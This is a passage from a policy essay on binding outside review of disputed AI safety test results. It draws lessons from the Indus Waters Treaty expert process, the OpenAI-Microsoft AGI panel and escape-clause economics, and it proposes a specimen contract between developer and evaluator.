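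A reviewer with the Board's powers could rule that one AI model had crossed a threshold, and the developer could then raise the threshold for its next model.

### Engineers and judges on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, between the hostile states of India and Pakistan, separates technical questions from legal ones. It gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan the three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but the treaty restricts their design so that India cannot hold back too much water.

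A commission with one member from each country first tries to resolve disagreements. If it fails, a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer, can rule on technical matters listed in the treaty. A seven-member court of arbitration decides legal disputes. The rulings of both are binding.

The expert procedure worked fairly well the first time. Pakistan objected to India's Baglihar dam in 2005, and in 2007 a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, approved most of the design but required a slightly lower dam and less water storage. Both governments accepted his ruling. His reasons included a view on how the treaty let India flush sediment out of its reservoirs, but this did not settle the legal question for other dams. Pakistan raised it before a court of arbitration in a later case, and in 2013 the court prohibited the method at future plants.

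The two governments then disagreed about which procedure applied to the Kishenganga and Ratle plants. In 2016 India asked for a neutral expert and Pakistan asked for a court. The World Bank, which helps make the appointments, ended the impasse six years later by starting both. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) notes that the Bank had warned of "practical and legal challenges" in running them together. India took part in the expert's proceedings and boycotted the court, which it considers illegal. So India preferred the reviewer with the narrower job, though this was also the reviewer it had requested.

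On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India said it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". It then asked the neutral expert, the French engineer Michel Lino, to suspend the case India had brought.

Lino refused to suspend the proceedings. As the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026) explains, he thought a suspension would let one party decide alone when they stopped and resumed. India withdrew, so he held his November 2025 meeting in Vienna with only Pakistan present, but he kept India informed and left it free to return. In June 2025, the court of arbitration had similarly found that neither side could unilaterally suspend a dispute process already under way, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming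 IWT rights*.

Pakistan wanted Lino to obtain India's promise not to pour concrete for part of the Ratle dam's spillway until 30 days after a planned site visit. Lino could keep the case going, but in April 2025 he decided that his authority covered only the proceedings, so he could not stop India from building. He warned that India might later have to alter finished work. Pakistan's water commissioner told him that undoing such work would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible".

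Pakistan also asked for a quick partial ruling by mid-June 2026. Lino replied, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* (2025), that the parts of the design depend on one another. If he ruled on the spillway before deciding how much water the reservoir could hold, he might later find that he had overlooked something. This is a problem for anyone who wants to divide a dispute into small technical questions, because an expert who considers one question without the rest of the dispute can answer it quickly but wrongly.

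The court of arbitration did have the power to restrict construction. On 31 August 2026 it ruled that the treaty remained in force. It also prohibited India from raising the dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision, according to *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026). Under the schedule India had given Lino, the disputed concreting should have begun more than eight months before the ruling. India replied that the court's pronouncements would "have no effect" on its projects.

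Lino's process has continued without India. In July 2026, the Permanent Court of Arbitration announced a modelling exercise and a revised timetable (*PCA Press Release*, 2026). The court expects Lino's decision in July 2027, almost five years after his appointment.

India left because of an attack unrelated to the dams, not because of anything Lino had decided about spillways, so narrowing his question would not have kept it in. The separation probably helped India accept an outside expert in normal times, but it couldn't protect the procedure from a crisis between the two countries.

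### Agreeing on the standard in advance

If the parties settle the standard before a dispute, they can estimate the chance of an adverse ruling, and they don't have to negotiate while a product is waiting for release. But the standard won't cover dangers they failed to foresee, and a developer can train a model to do well on a test it knows is coming.

A standard can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Under an agreement dating from 2019, Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI by the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit for early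 investors. That definition is much easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but a company might earn $100 billion from fairly ordinary software, or build AGI and lose money on it.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Previously, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early to escape its obligations, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI needed a deal with Microsoft to complete its corporate restructuring, and some of its promised investment depended on the restructuring. Microsoft therefore had the bargaining power to get independent review.

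The companies also reduced how much Microsoft would lose from an AGI ruling, which presumably made it easier to give the decision to a panel. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended other benefits, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention the panel, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram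 contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists.

The panel lasted six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the immediate reason for the new terms was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, so a disagreement about AGI does not seem to have ended the panel.

Microsoft and OpenAI removed the need for a judge by replacing a hard question with a date. That was sensible for payments but would work poorly for safety, because nobody knows in advance when a model will become dangerous.

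### Choosing reviewers together

Joint selection lowers the chance that a party loses because the reviewer favours the other side. Lafitte's ruling was easier for both governments to accept because neither had picked him alone. But if each side can veto candidates, either can stall by rejecting every one. The agreement therefore needs an outside body to make the appointment and a deadline for that body. The six-year delay in the Indus dispute shows why the deadline matters.

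Joint selection also favours people whom nobody strongly dislikes. A specialist who has publicly criticized AI companies may be an excellent judge of their tests but have little chance of appointment. If only the developer and the evaluator choose, the public has no vote.

Meta selected the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, then chose other members together with them. It funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome decision by withholding money but doesn't remove its influence over who the first members were.

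### Showing secrets only to the panel

The cost of disclosure, d, falls if a developer can show evidence to the reviewers without making it public. In the World Trade Organization dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, special rules kept the most sensitive business information on isolated computers in secure rooms. An AI developer could similarly let a panel test a model on the company's own machines, so that the panel learns what the model does without taking a copy.

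The public gives up the chance to check the panel's reasoning. Redactions in current evaluator contracts have the same effect, but mistakes in a binding ruling are more serious because the parties have to follow it. Letting lawyers and a specialist from each side see everything the panel sees, under a duty of confidentiality, would partly remedy this, because people with an interest in finding errors could look for them. It would also prevent the situation in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic had to answer a security concern that the government had not explained in writing.

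The protection would be weaker if the secret evidence came from an intelligence agency, since the agency might refuse to show it even to the panel. The agreement could require the panel to disregard any evidence it hasn't seen, but a government that really had evidence of danger would probably ignore the result.

### Deadlines, exits and temporary escape

A deadline limits the harm from delay but makes the review less thorough. Lino's refusal to issue a quick partial ruling frustrated Pakistan, but he had a good reason for it. A right of exit keeps a party from being stuck with a reviewer who turns out to be unreasonable, but it also lets the party threaten to leave whenever it expects to lose.

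The Indus Waters Treaty gives neither country the right to withdraw on its own. Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* explains that the treaty stays in force until both countries ratify a replacement, and that India's "abeyance" has no standing in international treaty law. With no lawful way to leave, India stopped attending commission meetings, sharing data on river flows and taking part in dispute proceedings, and nobody could make it resume.

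The political scientist Peter Rosendorff has argued that agreements last longer if they let a party break the rules temporarily and accept a penalty. He and Helen Milner set out a version of the argument in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), and he applied it to the World Trade Organization in *Stability and Rigidity* (2005). Governments sometimes face sudden political pressure to protect an industry. If they can only obey or leave, intense pressure can destroy the agreement. If a government can raise a tariff for a while and accept a penalty, it can return to the rules when the pressure falls. More governments will also sign such an agreement. Rosendorff accepts that governments will cooperate less from year to year.

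The size of the penalty matters a great deal. As a simplified example, suppose staying in an agreement is worth W = 100 to a company, v is what it gains by breaking a rule this year, and k is the price of a temporary escape. Its choices are worth:

- Obey: W
- Leave: v
- Escape: v − k + W

Suppose v is 10 in 90% of years, 60 in 8% and 150 in 2%. Without an escape clause, the company obeys when v is 10 or 60 and leaves when v is 150. The chance that it leaves within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

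If the agreement includes an escape clause with a price of 40, the company never leaves, but it breaks the rule in 10% of years, including the years when v is 60 and it would otherwise have obeyed. At a price of 80, it obeys when v is 60 and uses the clause only when v is 150. Above 100, it would rather leave than pay. The best price is therefore just below the value of staying in the agreement, but that price is hard to set because the company knows the value better than anyone else does.

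One objection is that a developer will escape binding review when safety matters most. A model that makes v equal to 150 is probably the most capable the company has built, and so perhaps the most dangerous. In trade, a government that imposes high tariffs for a year can compensate foreign exporters for the money they lose, but no later payment will reverse an epidemic that the model helps someone start.

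A fair reply, based on Rosendorff's argument, is that the company in the example would have left the agreement and released that model anyway. The escape clause did not cause the release, and it kept the company's later models under review. But this reply works only when the company is free to leave, as with treaties and voluntary pledges, which a party can abandon if it can tolerate the consequences. If a court or regulator can hold the company to its promise, an escape clause removes a restraint that would otherwise have worked.

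Temporary escape therefore seems more suitable for an agreement between two governments than for a developer's domestic contract. Even then, the agreement could limit escape to less dangerous models, or require the escaping government to keep inspectors in place and use the model only inside a secure facility.

### A specimen procedure

The suggested terms below are for a contract between a developer and an outside evaluator, in a country whose courts will enforce it. They cover a disputed test result for a model the developer has not yet released.

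| Term | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the stored version of the model reach the named threshold, using the harness and scoring method that both sides fixed before the test and the safety policy in force when the test began? |
| Referral | Either side can refer the result within 5 days of the evaluator's final report |
| Panel | Three specialists drawn by lot from a list of 15 whom both sides approved beforehand for fixed terms; a lawyer advises them but has no vote |
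| Evidence | The panel sees the full test and transcripts and can run the model on the developer's computers; each side's lawyers and one specialist see the same material in confidence |
| Burden of proof | The evaluator must show that the agreed method puts the result over the threshold; the developer must then show that the result is more likely wrong than right |
| Failed test | The model counts as over the threshold until a new test produces a usable result |
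| Status during review | No release; internal use continues under the safeguards promised for that threshold |
| Deadline | 21 days, with one extension of 10 days if two panel members vote for it; the clock stops while the developer owes the panel evidence |
| Effect | If the model is over the threshold, the developer must apply the promised safeguards before release; if not, the hold ends |
| Publication | The panel publishes its answer and reasons, without the secret evidence |
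| Challenge | Only in court, and only for fraud, a hidden conflict of interest, or an answer to a different question |
| Exit | Either side can leave with 12 months' notice, but pending cases continue |

The wording of the question stops the developer from changing the threshold after seeing the result. It also settles points that the imaginary 50-hour threshold left open, such as how to score cheating. Because METR did not trust its own result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule for failed tests would have kept that model on hold until METR could repair its tasks. OpenAI might well have objected, since METR's shortage of long tasks was not OpenAI's fault.

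The burden of proof is a compromise. Suppose that wrongly holding a safe model would cost C = $100 million, and that wrongly releasing an unsafe one would cause H = $2 billion of expected harm. If P is the chance that the model is unsafe, holding it is the cheaper choice when PH is greater than (1 − P)C, which means

P > C / (C + H)

With these numbers, the panel should hold the model if the chance that it is unsafe is above about 5%. "More likely than not" would be the right standard only if the two mistakes were equally harmful. But if a developer had to prove safety with 95% confidence, it would lose many more cases and might never sign. Under the specimen, the developer must prove its case, but to a lower standard than the public might want. The contract could set a higher standard for the most dangerous abilities.

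The largest gap is that the panel does not judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer could lose the case, add weak safeguards and release the model. The parties could let the same panel decide whether the safeguards are adequate, but that decision calls for more judgement and would give the panel much more control over the product. Alternatively, a regulator could keep that decision, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

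### Capture, scarce experts and changing models

A developer that appears before the same reviewers every year has more chance to win their favour than an evaluator that appears once. Drawing reviewers by lot reduces this risk if most of the specialists on the list are honest. Suppose 3 of the 15 secretly favour the developer. They would hold a majority on a randomly drawn panel of three about 8% of the time. If the developer could name one of them to the panel and the other two members were drawn by lot, the chance would rise to about 27%.

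But if 8 of the 15 favour the developer, a randomly drawn panel will have a majority on its side about 55% of the time. The specimen lets the developer approve the whole list, so this could happen within the rules. Letting a public body nominate some of the specialists would reduce this risk, though governments have their own interests in these models. Fixed terms would at least prevent the developer from removing a specialist right after an adverse ruling.

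The shortage of specialists makes it harder to find impartial panelists. METR and Apollo Research already work with leading developers. If METR is a party to a dispute, its staff cannot sit on the panel, and employees of a rival developer have an interest in delaying the model. A strict rule on conflicts of interest could leave fewer than 15 eligible people who understand a subject such as automated attacks on networks.

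Many disputes need less specialized knowledge than that. A statistician with no connection to AI companies could decide whether the results support an estimate, and an experienced software engineer could check whether a task was broken. The panel could hire help for the rest. Lino did something similar, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* lists separate terms of reference for modelling specialists. Hiring help takes time, though, and 21 days may be too short if the panel needs to design a new test.

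A model can also change faster than a dam. A developer could retrain the model slightly on day 10 and argue that the dispute concerned a version it no longer planned to sell. The specimen's stored copy keeps evidence from being lost, as some was in the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI had shut down the main model involved. The contract should also extend the hold to any later version built from the same model, until the developer shows with the agreed test that the change removed the disputed ability. A developer that had fixed the problem could then release its model sooner.

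The contract could also let the evaluator reopen a case if someone finds a better harness or prompt for a model the panel has cleared. That would help with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and neither the panel nor the developer can recall them.
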